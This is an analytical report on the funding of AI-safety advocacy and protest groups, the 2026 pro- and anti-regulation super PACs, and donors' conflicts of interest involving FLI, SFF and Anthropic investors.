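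MIRI could afford this change because it had savings, some of them from the cryptocurrency boom that also enriched FLI. In May 2021, the month of the Shiba Inu gift, an anonymous donor gave MIRI cryptocurrency worth about $15.6 million. Buterin gave it ether, the currency of the Ethereum platform, worth about $4.4 million. For several years, MIRI did not have to ask the public for money.

That ended in late 2025, when MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. SFF's 2025 award included a pledge to match about the first $1.6 million that other donors gave to the fundraiser. The target was ten times what PauseAI said it had spent since 2023.

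MIRI had advantages over the pause groups. It had spent more than twenty years getting to know donors, and many people in the field had first learned about AI risk from Yudkowsky's writing. Its campaign also reached the public through a book that readers paid for themselves. A new protest group has none of these advantages, and has to show results before it has the money to produce them.

### The newer grassroots groups

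Several organisations founded since PauseAI do similar work with a different message. Vael Gates founded Humans in Control (2026), an American group, in January 2026. It aims to make AI safeguards a serious issue in the 2028 presidential election and, in the long run, to bring about an international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate organisation 350.org, took over as executive director in August.

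Humans in Control relies on volunteers. Its paid staff train the first of them, who then recruit and lead teams of others. The group discusses jobs, child safety and data centres as well as catastrophic risks. Its first tasks are to find people in states with early primaries and to see whether they stay, which it admits it is too early to judge.

Its fundraising seems designed to avoid PauseAI's difficulties. It has a charity that trains volunteers and a 501(c)(4) for work aimed at candidates. It asks for larger commitments over several years to pay its staff, and for small recurring donations to build a broad base of donors, which would make the loss of one large donor less dangerous. The group takes money from employees of the leading AI companies but not from the companies' founders or top executives.

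Gates later helped compile a survey of such groups. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, published on November 25, argued that grassroots organising, by both charities and 501(c)(4) bodies, has received far too little money compared with other AI safety work. Most of the survey's entries came from the groups themselves, and nobody had independently checked their claims. Gates had founded one of the groups but no longer ran it, and wrote in a private capacity.

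PauseAI's plan for steady growth would cost $1 million a year, and Coefficient alone expected to give about a thousand times as much to AI safety in 2026. A very small change in the field's spending would therefore transform these groups. This does not prove that grassroots work deserves more money, since a donor may reasonably doubt that it is effective.

Gates believes that people who expect their organisation to run out of money may become so cautious that they pass up ambitious projects, and then have less to show the next donor. PauseAI's unfilled post and the end of PauseAI UK's funding are consistent with this, although a group can also be cautious for good reasons. Gates urged donors to give within weeks, not months, because a group needs time to turn money into trained organisers and Gates expects the opportunity to slow down AI to be short.

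## Who else now pays for public pressure, and who is still left out?

In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune finances Coefficient Giving, backed a grant to a pause group. That year new donors, many of them AI company staff, gave tens of millions of dollars to help elect politicians who favour regulating AI. FLI, Tallinn and a few individuals are no longer the only large sources of money for public pressure. But most of the new money went to election campaigns, and very little to protest, local organising or campaigns against named companies.

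### Moskovitz's share of the SFF round

When the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced its 2026 round, it named Tallinn as the only funder and expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million. The round reached $63.6 million because Moskovitz joined with about $29 million. Tallinn gave about $35 million, almost the same as in 2025, so Moskovitz's money did not replace Tallinn's.

Moskovitz contributed to 70 awards. The table shows his five largest contributions, followed by four groups that use outside tactics. Tallinn's amounts include matching pledges.

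| Recipient in SFF's 2026 round | Moskovitz | Tallinn |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure (runs LessWrong) | $3,011,000 | $671,000 |
| Effective Institutions Project | $1,723,000 | $469,000 |
| AI Alignment Foundation | $1,541,000 | $306,000 |
| Palisade Research | $1,360,000 | $482,000 |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | $1,246,000 | $355,000 |
| LASST | $553,000 | $459,000 |
| PauseAI Global | $480,000 | $1,017,000 |
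| PauseAI Deutschland | $0 | $38,000 |
| Humans in Control | $0 | $23,000 |

The $480,000 for PauseAI Global was 1.7 percent of Moskovitz's money in the round, but about as much as FLI had given PauseAI in three years.

It is harder to tell what the grant reveals about Moskovitz's own views, because a recommender who favoured PauseAI may have chosen it for him. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list shows that he did not simply add a fixed percentage to Tallinn's grants. He gave $1 million to Dovetail, a research group, while Tallinn gave it $19,000. But this may only mean that they trusted different recommenders. Still, he could have removed the PauseAI grant at the end, so he at least accepted it.

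SFF credits this money to Moskovitz personally and not to Coefficient Giving, which has its own staff and makes its own decisions. Coefficient does not appear to have announced a grant to any protest or pause group since the start of 2025. Funding for mass communication is harder to rule out, because an organisation can spend a general grant on videos or advertising as well as research. The old division of labour therefore seems to hold for Coefficient, but no longer for Moskovitz, its main donor. Longview Philanthropy's role is even harder to check, because it mostly advises wealthy donors, who can keep their gifts private.

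### Lightcone Commons

Moskovitz and Tallinn also share the costs of a second system. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, launched it in the summer of 2026 as a faster and more open version of SFF's rounds. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, listed tentative pledges of about $24 million for the first round:

- $10 million from Tallinn, if other donors gave $10 million too
- about $5 million from Moskovitz, who would give $10 million over the first year if the round went well
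- more than $5 million from two anonymous donors
- about $4 million from two existing funds for AI safety, and small sums from two individuals.

Donors and evaluators each list the projects they would fund, in order of priority. When several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to the amounts they are giving away. Suppose Tallinn is giving away $10 million in a round, Moskovitz is giving away $5 million, and both want a protest group to get $150,000. Tallinn would pay $100,000 and Moskovitz $50,000. If Moskovitz didn't want to fund the group, Tallinn still could, but he would have to pay the full $150,000.

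Several of Habryka's changes should help campaigners. Evaluators now consider projects on equal terms whether or not they have a speculation grant, so one supporter with a budget is enough. The platform accepts 501(c)(4) organisations, although some of its donors can give only to charitable work. Two of the first evaluators, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, are campaigners themselves.

Habryka planned to announce the first recommendations by October 23, 2026, but it is unclear whether they included any campaign group. A group that SFF has turned down can now try to convince a second set of evaluators. But it still depends largely on the same two donors, who supplied all the money for SFF's 2026 round and more than half of the pledges to Lightcone Commons.

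### Donors to the 2026 elections

Much more money went into the US midterm elections. The first big super PAC for AI, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state AI laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). In April 2026, Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

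Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later. It consists of a 501(c)(4) called Public First Action and several super PACs, including one that supports Democrats and one that supports Republicans. Other groups joined its side in 2026.

| Group that favours regulation | Who pays or runs it | Known money |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei, some of its researchers and undisclosed donors | More than $80M raised by June |
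| Guardrails Alliance | AI company employees, a teachers' union and a professors' association | $11.7M raised by mid-October |
| Tomorrow Together | Run by Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy | $4M in announced spending |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple | No figure |
| Dream NYC | Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street | No figure |

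Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million but barred it from spending the money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Amodei separately gave $1 million to the network. The restriction on Anthropic's gift probably had a limited effect, because a group that pays for its educational work with one donor's money can spend more of its other donations on elections.

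The other donors are hard to identify. Public First Action says it has raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Even if that total included all of Anthropic's $40 million, at least as much came from others, and as a 501(c)(4), Public First Action doesn't have to name them. In the second quarter of 2026 it passed nearly $10 million to its super PAC for Democrats, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The election filings list only the nonprofit. Transformer, though generally sympathetic to AI safety, objected to this in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. It pointed out that Leading the Future also has a nonprofit with undisclosed donors but does not use it as its main tool for influencing elections.

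Neither FLI nor Tallinn is among the publicly named donors to these groups. FLI is a charity, so it has to stay out of elections. Tallinn is Estonian and probably can't contribute either, because US law bars foreign citizens from contributing to elections unless they are permanent residents. The people who paid for FLI's open letters and SFF's grants therefore had little to do with the largest new source of money for public pressure.

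Many of the individual donors work in AI. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Aryan Bhatt of Redwood Research. Another donor, Jacob Eliosoff, runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community. Eliosoff started giving after seeing how much Leading the Future was raising, and worried that politicians would be afraid to speak if a rich and ruthless group might attack them. Public First Action's organisers gave a similar explanation in June, when they raised $20 million in ten days.

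### What the election money bought

Supporters of regulation raised less than the industry but spent more. According to Gage's figures, which come from Transformer's tracker of election filings, they had spent $44.4 million by November 6, compared with the industry's $27.9 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites another tracker that puts the total for both sides at $79 million, about $7 million higher. Even if the whole difference were industry money, supporters of regulation would still have spent about $10 million more.

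Leading the Future said it had raised $140 million, but its known spending and the just over $20 million it had left after the elections add up to much less. Some of the rest may have gone to its nonprofit, which doesn't report to the FEC in the same way, and some may have been pledges that donors never paid. Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI employees objected. Their objections were an effective form of pressure that didn't need a philanthropic grant.

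The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, ten times what PauseAI Global received from SFF. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later called for aggressive federal regulation of AI companies. Both networks could therefore consider the race a partial failure.

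After this, Leading the Future mostly avoided close races. It even spent $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). The most it spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost.

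The results on the other side look better than they are. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed candidates with AI industry backing or weak records on regulation. Gage counts eleven targets, all defeated, but Senator Jon Husted was on both groups' lists, so there were really ten. Nine were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez, was a California Democrat, so the national swing can't explain his defeat. Public First's results also followed party lines. The Democrats it backed won, including Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, the California bill that FLI supported, while most of the Republicans it backed lost.

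These groups asked voters to elect people who would regulate AI, which is a much milder demand than a pause. A donor who wants to stop the development of superintelligence may still think that electing a more sympathetic Congress is worth the money. But none of this money goes towards building PauseAI's membership or paying its organisers.

### Coalitions with backers from outside the field

Some organisations that were never mainly concerned with extinction have also begun to campaign on AI. The Pro-Human AI Coalition has more than 50 member organisations, including the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank. Frank McCourt, a property billionaire who once owned the Los Angeles Dodgers baseball team, founded the coalition with Anthony Aguirre of FLI and three others. Despite the similar name, it is separate from the coalition that FLI gathered around its Pro-Human AI Declaration.

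McCourt also founded Project Liberty, whose institute had endorsed FLI's declaration only with reservations. Project Liberty and FLI now both sit on the coalition's steering committee, along with Omidyar, the philanthropic group of eBay's founder, and Mila, the Montreal research institute.

Only one of the coalition's five areas of work is mainly about persuading the public. In that area, it plans to develop campaigns with messages that move people "from concern to action". The other four are coordinating policy, designing safer AI systems, bringing together countries other than the United States and China, and creating demand for better products. The coalition appears to have brought in new allies, but it does not publish a budget, so it is unclear how much McCourt, Omidyar or FLI contributes or how much of the money is new.

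*Humanity AI's First $18M* (Griffin, 2026) reports that Humanity AI, a joint fund of ten foundations, committed $500 million over five years from October 2025. At $100 million a year, this would exceed SFF's largest round, but the first grants, in May 2026, came to only $18.1 million. They included $3 million for the research institute Data & Society to lead a project on AI and civic life. A fund with such broad interests might pay for public education or community work on AI, but it is less likely to support groups that demand a pause.

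### Groups that are still short of money

SFF's award to PauseAI Global made that group much richer but did little for other protest groups. PauseAI US has not won an award in any of SFF's main rounds from 2024 to 2026. PauseAI Global may pass some of its money to national chapters, but it is unlikely to share any with PauseAI US, which it has disowned.

Local organising has attracted even less money. Humans in Control received $23,000 from SFF in 2026. Yet local campaigns can succeed. In November, voters in ten states voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, by Gage's count. Many of these voters were probably more worried about their neighbourhoods and electricity bills than about extinction. AI safety donors could support such campaigns, but they would have to accept that the participants have different priorities.

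Campaigns against named companies are also short of money, though legal work is a partial exception. LASST won more than $1 million from SFF in 2026. The Midas Project has won nothing in SFF's main rounds since 2024, though it may not have applied. Many of the new donors also work for the companies that such groups criticise. An Anthropic employee can give to Public First without opposing Anthropic, which also supports regulation, but giving to a group that protests outside Anthropic's offices would be much more awkward.

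## Do the donors steer the campaigns, and does their money discredit them?

Vitalik Buterin gave FLI almost all its money. He dislikes much of what FLI now does with it but can only object. Jaan Tallinn helps run FLI, has paid for most of SFF's grants, and made a fortune by investing in Anthropic, one of the companies these campaigns want to restrain. Small groups such as PauseAI have few other donors to turn to if they offend one. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a plot by rich donors. There is little evidence of such a plot or of donors giving orders, but some groups have financial reasons to keep quiet about particular companies.

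### A gift without conditions

On March 13, 2026, Buterin explained on X why he disagreed with FLI. FLI had won him over in 2021 with a plan to address all the major existential risks, including nuclear war and biological threats, and to promote peace and help people find out what is true. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* quotes his description of the plan. Buterin believed that FLI had since made cultural and political action its main method.

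FLI's spending supports part of this. FLI began with research grants and later expanded its marketing, but more than half of its 2025 budget still went to other organisations.

Buterin's main worry was that well-funded political action can easily produce solutions that are authoritarian and fragile, even if nobody intends this. His example was FLI's work on biological risks. FLI wants machines that make biological material, as well as AI models, to refuse dangerous requests, but users can trick a model into complying or retrain it. Buterin feared that governments relying on such refusals would next want to ban open-source AI, and then help one supposedly responsible company dominate the world. Other countries would treat anyone who tried this as an enemy.

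He also pointed out that governments usually exempt their national security agencies from restrictions on dangerous technology, although these agencies can be a source of the danger. CoinDesk's *Shiba Inu's shib created a $1 billion AI war chest* reports that he cited leaks from government laboratories. The $1 billion in the headline is roughly twice the size of FLI's fortune, because half of the coins went to Indian Covid relief.

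Each step in Buterin's argument is possible, but none has to follow from the one before. A government could require AI models to refuse dangerous requests and also pay for vaccines and disease monitoring. His point about exemptions is stronger, but it applies to almost any regulation of dangerous technology, whoever campaigns for it.

According to Buterin, FLI defends the change by arguing that human-level AI is coming so quickly that FLI must act now to counter the lobbying budgets of large AI companies. After the veto of SB 1047, FLI chief executive Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark had already argued in FLI's 2024 report that if broad agreement was not enough to pass a law, more research papers probably would not be either.

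Buterin supported some of FLI's political work. He praised FLI's Pro-Human AI Declaration, published nine days earlier, for uniting conservatives, progressives and libertarians, as well as people in America, Europe and China. He also welcomed FLI's research on how to avoid concentrating power. The declaration was itself cultural and political action, and FLI had spent months recruiting unions and churches to support it, so Buterin seems to object mainly to campaigns that would give governments or a single company too much control.

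Buterin had raised his concerns with FLI privately several times before he went public. He had no other way to influence it, because the gift was unconditional. The Indian relief fund, which received the other half of the coins, used part of its money to support Balvi, Buterin's own research initiative, so he regained some say over that part.

On its finances page, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) says the gift, which came without conditions, helps to guarantee its independence. FLI can attack any AI company without worrying that a donor will stop giving. But its five directors mostly have to convince each other that its work is worth funding, whereas PauseAI regularly has to convince people outside the organisation. Ordinary supporters can't put much pressure on FLI by withholding donations, since donors other than the Lightcone Foundation gave it less than $37,000 in 2025.

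Stricter conditions, however, could have tied FLI to a plan from 2021, before ChatGPT existed and before most politicians had thought about AI. A donor who wants some protection without fixing the plan could give the money in instalments, but then the recipient has to keep the donor happy.

### Tallinn's overlapping roles

Tallinn has much more influence than Buterin. He co-founded FLI, sits on its board, and was one of the Lightcone Foundation's four directors in 2022. He supplied over half the money for SFF's 2026 round and nearly all of it in earlier years. He has also had close ties to AI companies. He was once an investor director of DeepMind, according to SCAI's biography.

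He led Anthropic's first large funding round, worth $124 million, in May 2021, the same month as Buterin's gift to FLI. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical article about the funding of groups that evaluate AI companies, says he is an observer on Anthropic's board. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic had made him a billionaire.

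Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). At that price, a 0.07% stake would be worth about $1 billion, roughly six times what SFF awarded from 2019 to 2025.

FLI accepts no money from governments, Big Tech or companies that try to build human-level AI, and it names Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI as examples. An earlier version of its finances page stated that donors did not influence its positions, "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn". On the current page, FLI describes him as one of five directors, all bound by the same conflict-of-interest rules, and maintains that no other donor has influence. The new wording makes his role sound more ordinary but does not change it, and FLI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* still describe him as the exception.

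These rules bar direct payments from Anthropic to FLI, and one director out of five cannot decide FLI's positions alone. But the rules apply to companies, not to their shareholders. An early investor could sell Anthropic shares and give FLI the proceeds without breaking the rule as FLI describes it. It is also unclear from FLI's public summary whether Tallinn steps aside when the directors discuss Anthropic. FLI's policy cannot govern what he does elsewhere, such as choosing which recommenders to trust with his money at SFF.

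It is unclear which way his investment would push him. A pause would probably make his Anthropic shares less valuable, so he appears to act against his financial interests when he funds PauseAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump had accused AI safety advocates of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. Some rules could have that effect, since a large company can afford compliance costs that would ruin a small one. But the accusation makes little sense for a halt to all frontier development, which would stop Anthropic too.

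In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began to trade, Tegmark, Aguirre and Jason Van Beek, FLI's head of government affairs, signed a public statement calling the company unsafe. A director who wanted to use FLI to protect his investment would surely have tried to prevent this. Tallinn may still have less visible influence, and the statement's website does not list him as a signatory.

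SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies on how they manage risks, has a more direct conflict. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* identifies Tallinn as its main funder and reports that an Anthropic researcher advises it on projects including its rating method. It also reports that SaferAI publishes no policy on disclosing conflicts of interest. The article concedes that SaferAI's three downgrades suggest its ratings aren't simply friendly, but argues that it should still disclose the relationship, as a drug institute would have to if an early investor in the drug company paid for its evaluations. This seems right, because a rating is useful only if readers trust it, and disclosure takes little effort.

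Dustin Moskovitz is in a similar position to Tallinn. He was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and an observer on its board, according to a New York Times report quoted by Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Moskovitz told the newspaper that he and his wife had invested to promote safety, and he has written on social media that Anthropic and AI in general are advancing too fast for society to control. The $1.5 million that SFF awarded to PauseAI Global in 2026 therefore came entirely from two men who had helped finance Anthropic.

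### What a group may be afraid to say

FLI supplied 59 percent of PauseAI's income up to the end of 2025. There is no sign that it used this money to direct PauseAI, and it had little reason to, because both organisations already wanted to halt the most advanced AI development before FLI gave most of the money. A funder that chooses groups it already agrees with gets the campaigns it wants without giving instructions. PauseAI's dependence on FLI would matter more if the two disagreed, for instance if PauseAI wanted to criticise one of FLI's coalitions.

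PauseAI UK, whose only source of income was due to end in June 2026, has accepted a different risk by taking money from donors who want to hide their names from the public. Its director, Joseph Miller, would have preferred to publish every gift, but donors offered much of the available money only if they could stay anonymous.

Donors can have good reasons to stay anonymous. Some work for AI companies and fear that their employers would retaliate. Others also support political candidates and don't want industry super PACs to attack those candidates in revenge. Some fund think tanks or quiet advocates who want no connection with protest, and others want to avoid requests from other charities.

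The danger is that someone could use the group for another purpose. An investor in one AI company could pay it to protest against a competitor, or a speculator who had bet on falling share prices could pay it to campaign for a pause. PauseAI UK tries to guard against this with several rules:

- It collects basic details from anyone who gives more than £1,000 and checks whether they are under sanctions.
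- It asks people who give more than £10,000 where the money came from, whether they act for anyone else and whether they have major investments in AI.
- Its board must approve gifts, and it returns the money if a donor tries to influence strategy.
- Advisers who recommend donations to others face the same checks as donors.

It also considered keeping donors' names secret from itself, but outsiders could not verify that it really didn't know them.

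These rules should stop an obvious attempt to buy a campaign. They can't do much about a donor who makes no demands but might give again, because staff may guess what that donor would like. The public also has to trust the board, whose four members, including Miller, were all long-standing PauseAI members. The arrangement is awkward for a movement that wants to show a pause is an ordinary, popular idea, because some of its own donors will not support it openly.

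*The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public letter from November 2026, raised the same problem on a larger scale. It accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. Its signatories also objected that the company used a reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges. The Center for AI Safety organised the letter and announced it in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

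One of the charges concerned Anthropic's safety policy, which no longer committed the company to pause on its own, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. The letter's signatories included Nobel laureates, critics of AI safety and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed up AI. More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, claimed that other groups supported the letter privately but did not sign because they feared for their relationships or funding. He named no groups, so nobody can check this. He also had an interest in this explanation, since it lets him count groups that did not sign as supporters. Some groups may have withheld their signatures because they consider Anthropic safer than its rivals or thought it unfair to single out one company.

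The fear would still be reasonable. Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders plan to give away 80 percent of theirs, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. If the company's pledge means 5 percent of all its shares, it is worth about $75 billion at the initial valuation, more than 130 times what the AI safety field received in 2025. Only some of this will go to AI safety, but a nonprofit that hopes for a small part has a reason to avoid a public quarrel. The Next Web pointed out that the money comes from the same few AI companies whether founders, employees or the companies give it.

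The fear did not stop everyone from signing. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI Global and Nate Soares of MIRI signed, although Tallinn had helped to fund their organisations. So did Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, which Tallinn also backs, and Jon Warnow of Humans in Control, which accepts gifts from employees of AI companies. But these groups probably had little hope of large grants from Anthropic's founders anyway.

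Geoffrey Irving's signature is more surprising. He is chief scientist of Resolution, the research organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, so he criticised a company in which his main donor had invested. Resolution already had its grant, which may have made it easier for him to sign. Smaller research groups still waiting for one would have taken a greater risk by signing.

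Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that helping AI companies is not why safety advocates raise the alarm, but that many risk becoming too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them. If he is right, the main damage from donors with ties to AI companies is that advocates never start some campaigns that would hurt those companies.

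### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks made the opposite accusation in November 2025, while he still advised Trump. He blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of rich donors, according to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the culture of technology and has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. She traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A larger total on her map is nearly $3 billion, about 71 percent of it from Coefficient Giving.

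That share is consistent with Manifund's count for 2025, in which Coefficient supplied 72 percent of the funding. But the total combines very different activities. The map includes university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs, and Coefficient has paid for technical research at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which the protesters want to stop. Research funding far exceeds campaign spending. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists one grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026 for general support, while FLI spent a total of $8.7 million on marketing and communications from 2023 to 2025.

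A rough calculation gives an idea of how much of the $3 billion could be for outside campaigning.

| Spending | Narrow estimate | Generous estimate |
|---|---|---|
| FLI, 2023 to 2025 | $8.7M (marketing only) | $79.9M (everything) |
| SFF, late 2023 to 2026 | $14.0M | $14.0M |
| Total | $22.7M | $93.9M |
| Compared with $3 billion | 0.8% | 3.1% |

The SFF figure covers groups that lobby, poll, litigate or protest, plus the Initiative Committee's advocacy and publicity grants in 2024. The generous estimate is certainly too high for FLI, because it includes research grants and private advice to officials. Both estimates leave out ControlAI, gifts from individuals and 2026 election money, and the years they cover may not match Weiss-Blatt's. Still, adding several million dollars a year for ControlAI would not change the conclusion that nearly all the money on the map paid for something other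 than public campaigns.

Weiss-Blatt has a stronger case when she argues that the movement is top-down and not grassroots. A few donors do supply most of its money, including PauseAI's, though PauseAI calls itself a grassroots organisation. But hundreds of people have marched with PauseAI, and some have worked for it full-time without pay. Donors' money does not easily explain why someone would give up a job to volunteer.

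The donors also disagree too much to be running a coordinated plot. Buterin publicly criticised the organisation he had made rich, and Coefficient has mostly avoided the tactics that FLI and Tallinn paid for. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the movement was more fragmented and less sinister than its critics believed. He added that a danger is no less real because some rich people worry about it. A spokesperson for Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, said that it supported nonpartisan work on AI's risks and also saw enormous potential benefits in the technology.

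Other critics argue that talk of extinction serves the AI companies by making their products seem powerful or by persuading governments to allow only a few large firms. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers with a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no ties to companies. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority. The survey makes it hard to believe that companies or donors invented the concern, though researchers may be wrong about such risks, and those who worry may have been more willing to answer.

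### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI acted on similar suspicions in 2025, when it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The subpoenas were part of its court battle with Musk, who had sued the company. The recipients included FLI, Encode, LASST, The Midas Project, Ekō, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity and the San Francisco Foundation, which has no connection with SFF. According to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, OpenAI seemed to be asking in many of the subpoenas whether Musk had funded the groups or had any other involvement with them.

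Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, defended the demands as a way to preserve evidence and uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. According to The Decoder, he argued that Encode had become part of the wider case by taking Musk's side early on. But Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project said OpenAI had also demanded all the group's communications with journalists, which goes well beyond asking who funded it. The groups considered the demands intimidation. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, told The Decoder that any suggestion of hidden motives was false.

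OpenAI had some grounds for asking about Encode. According to an article on MEXC, the group had filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit and received money from FLI, which listed Musk as an adviser. Musk had paid for FLI's first research grants. However, almost all of FLI's money since 2021 has come from Buterin's gift, so a recent FLI grant would not be evidence that Musk paid for Encode's work. In *OpenAI #15*, thezvi collected reactions to the subpoenas, including some that mocked the idea that Musk funds AI safety nonprofits.

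Clear public accounts make it easier for a group to answer such accusations, but the episode probably made it harder to find out who pays for campaigns. Donors who saw a large company send legal demands to its critics have one more reason to ask for anonymity. Such demands may also force small groups to spend scarce money on lawyers.

### Whether the money created public opinion

Sacks claimed that "propaganda money" had changed American opinion, citing a poll in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. But the two countries differ in many other ways, including their press, politics and recent economic growth. A fairer test would compare the United States with similar countries where donors have spent little on AI safety, or measure opinion before and after the spending.

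The timing and scale of FLI's advertising also weaken Sacks's accusation. FLI launched its first multimillion-dollar advertising campaign three months after he made it. Its entire marketing budget for 2024 was $1.9 million, which is very little for changing minds in a country of more than 300 million people.

Americans' reasons for distrusting AI also differ from the donors'. The Seismic Foundation found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns, and Adelstein thinks people mostly worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. If the donors had created this distrust, extinction should rank much higher. FLI now advertises about jobs and children, which could strengthen the distrust that many people already felt.

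The industry has had plenty of money to argue the other side. Leading the Future started with more than $100 million, but by October 2026 it faced voters who wanted regulation and had reported no new donations for the previous quarter, according to Hashim and Irwin. This evidence is imperfect because the super PAC spent its money on electing candidates rather than improving AI's reputation. Sacks has since launched his own AI super PAC.

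Even a false accusation can hurt a campaign if politicians believe it. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit focused on fairness and accountability, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money on both sides had polarised the field. She thinks policymakers now treat AI safety as a cause to support or oppose, and pay too little attention to how AI already affects people's civil rights.

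## Did this money change the field's mix of tactics?

Donors paid for much more outside work in 2025 than in 2023. Such work still received only about 2 to 9 percent of the money in AI safety, and whether that share rose depends on what one counts. The money did not start the turn towards the public. FLI had already been rich for nearly two years when it published the pause letter, and volunteers founded PauseAI. But FLI's fortune made large-scale advertising possible, and a few grants paid for the protest groups' small staffs.

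### The size of outside spending in 2025

Neither FLI nor SFF sorts its spending by tactic, so the best available figure is a range. For FLI, the minimum is its marketing and communications costs and the maximum is everything it spent. Spending on its own programmes, excluding grants and administration, falls in between. For SFF, the minimum is the narrow list of advocacy groups and the maximum is the wide one. Manifund's total of $566 million for the field leaves out the $46.2 million that FLI spent, and adding it brings the total to about $612 million.

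| What counts as outside work in 2025 | FLI | SFF | Total | Share of the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's marketing and SFF's narrow list | $5.8M | $5.1M | $10.9M | 1.8% |
| FLI's own programmes and SFF's narrow list | $17.6M | $5.1M | $22.7M | 3.7% |
| FLI's own programmes and SFF's wide list | $17.6M | $9.7M | $27.3M | 4.5% |
| Everything FLI spent and SFF's wide list | $46.2M | $9.7M | $55.9M | 9.1% |

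FLI's grants account for most of the gap between the top and bottom rows. FLI gave away $26.7 million in 2025, mostly to recipients that are hard to identify, and some of it probably paid for research, so the bottom row is too high. The top row is too low because it leaves out FLI's campaign staff. A reasonable guess is about 4 percent.

The table leaves out groups funded by other donors, but including them would change the estimates little. Adding $3 million for ControlAI and all of MIRI's $6 million fundraising target would raise the lowest estimate to about 3 percent. The table also leaves out unpaid work, which is a more serious omission because protest groups depend on it.

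FLI's budget was about 11 percent of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety that year. Outside work was less unusual among the other funders, though. They provided about $203 million of the field's money, and between 5 and 28 percent of that went to outside work, depending on the definition.

### Growth can go with a falling share

By the narrowest measure, outside spending grew from $4.4 million in 2024 to $10.9 million in 2025. Coefficient was also growing fast. The comparison below uses Coefficient's own count of its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, because that count covers both years. The 2026 column is an estimate that holds FLI's marketing spending at its 2025 level and adds the full $8 million FLI announced for its Protect What's Human advertisements.

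| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's marketing and SFF's narrow list | $4.4M | $10.9M | about $16.3M |
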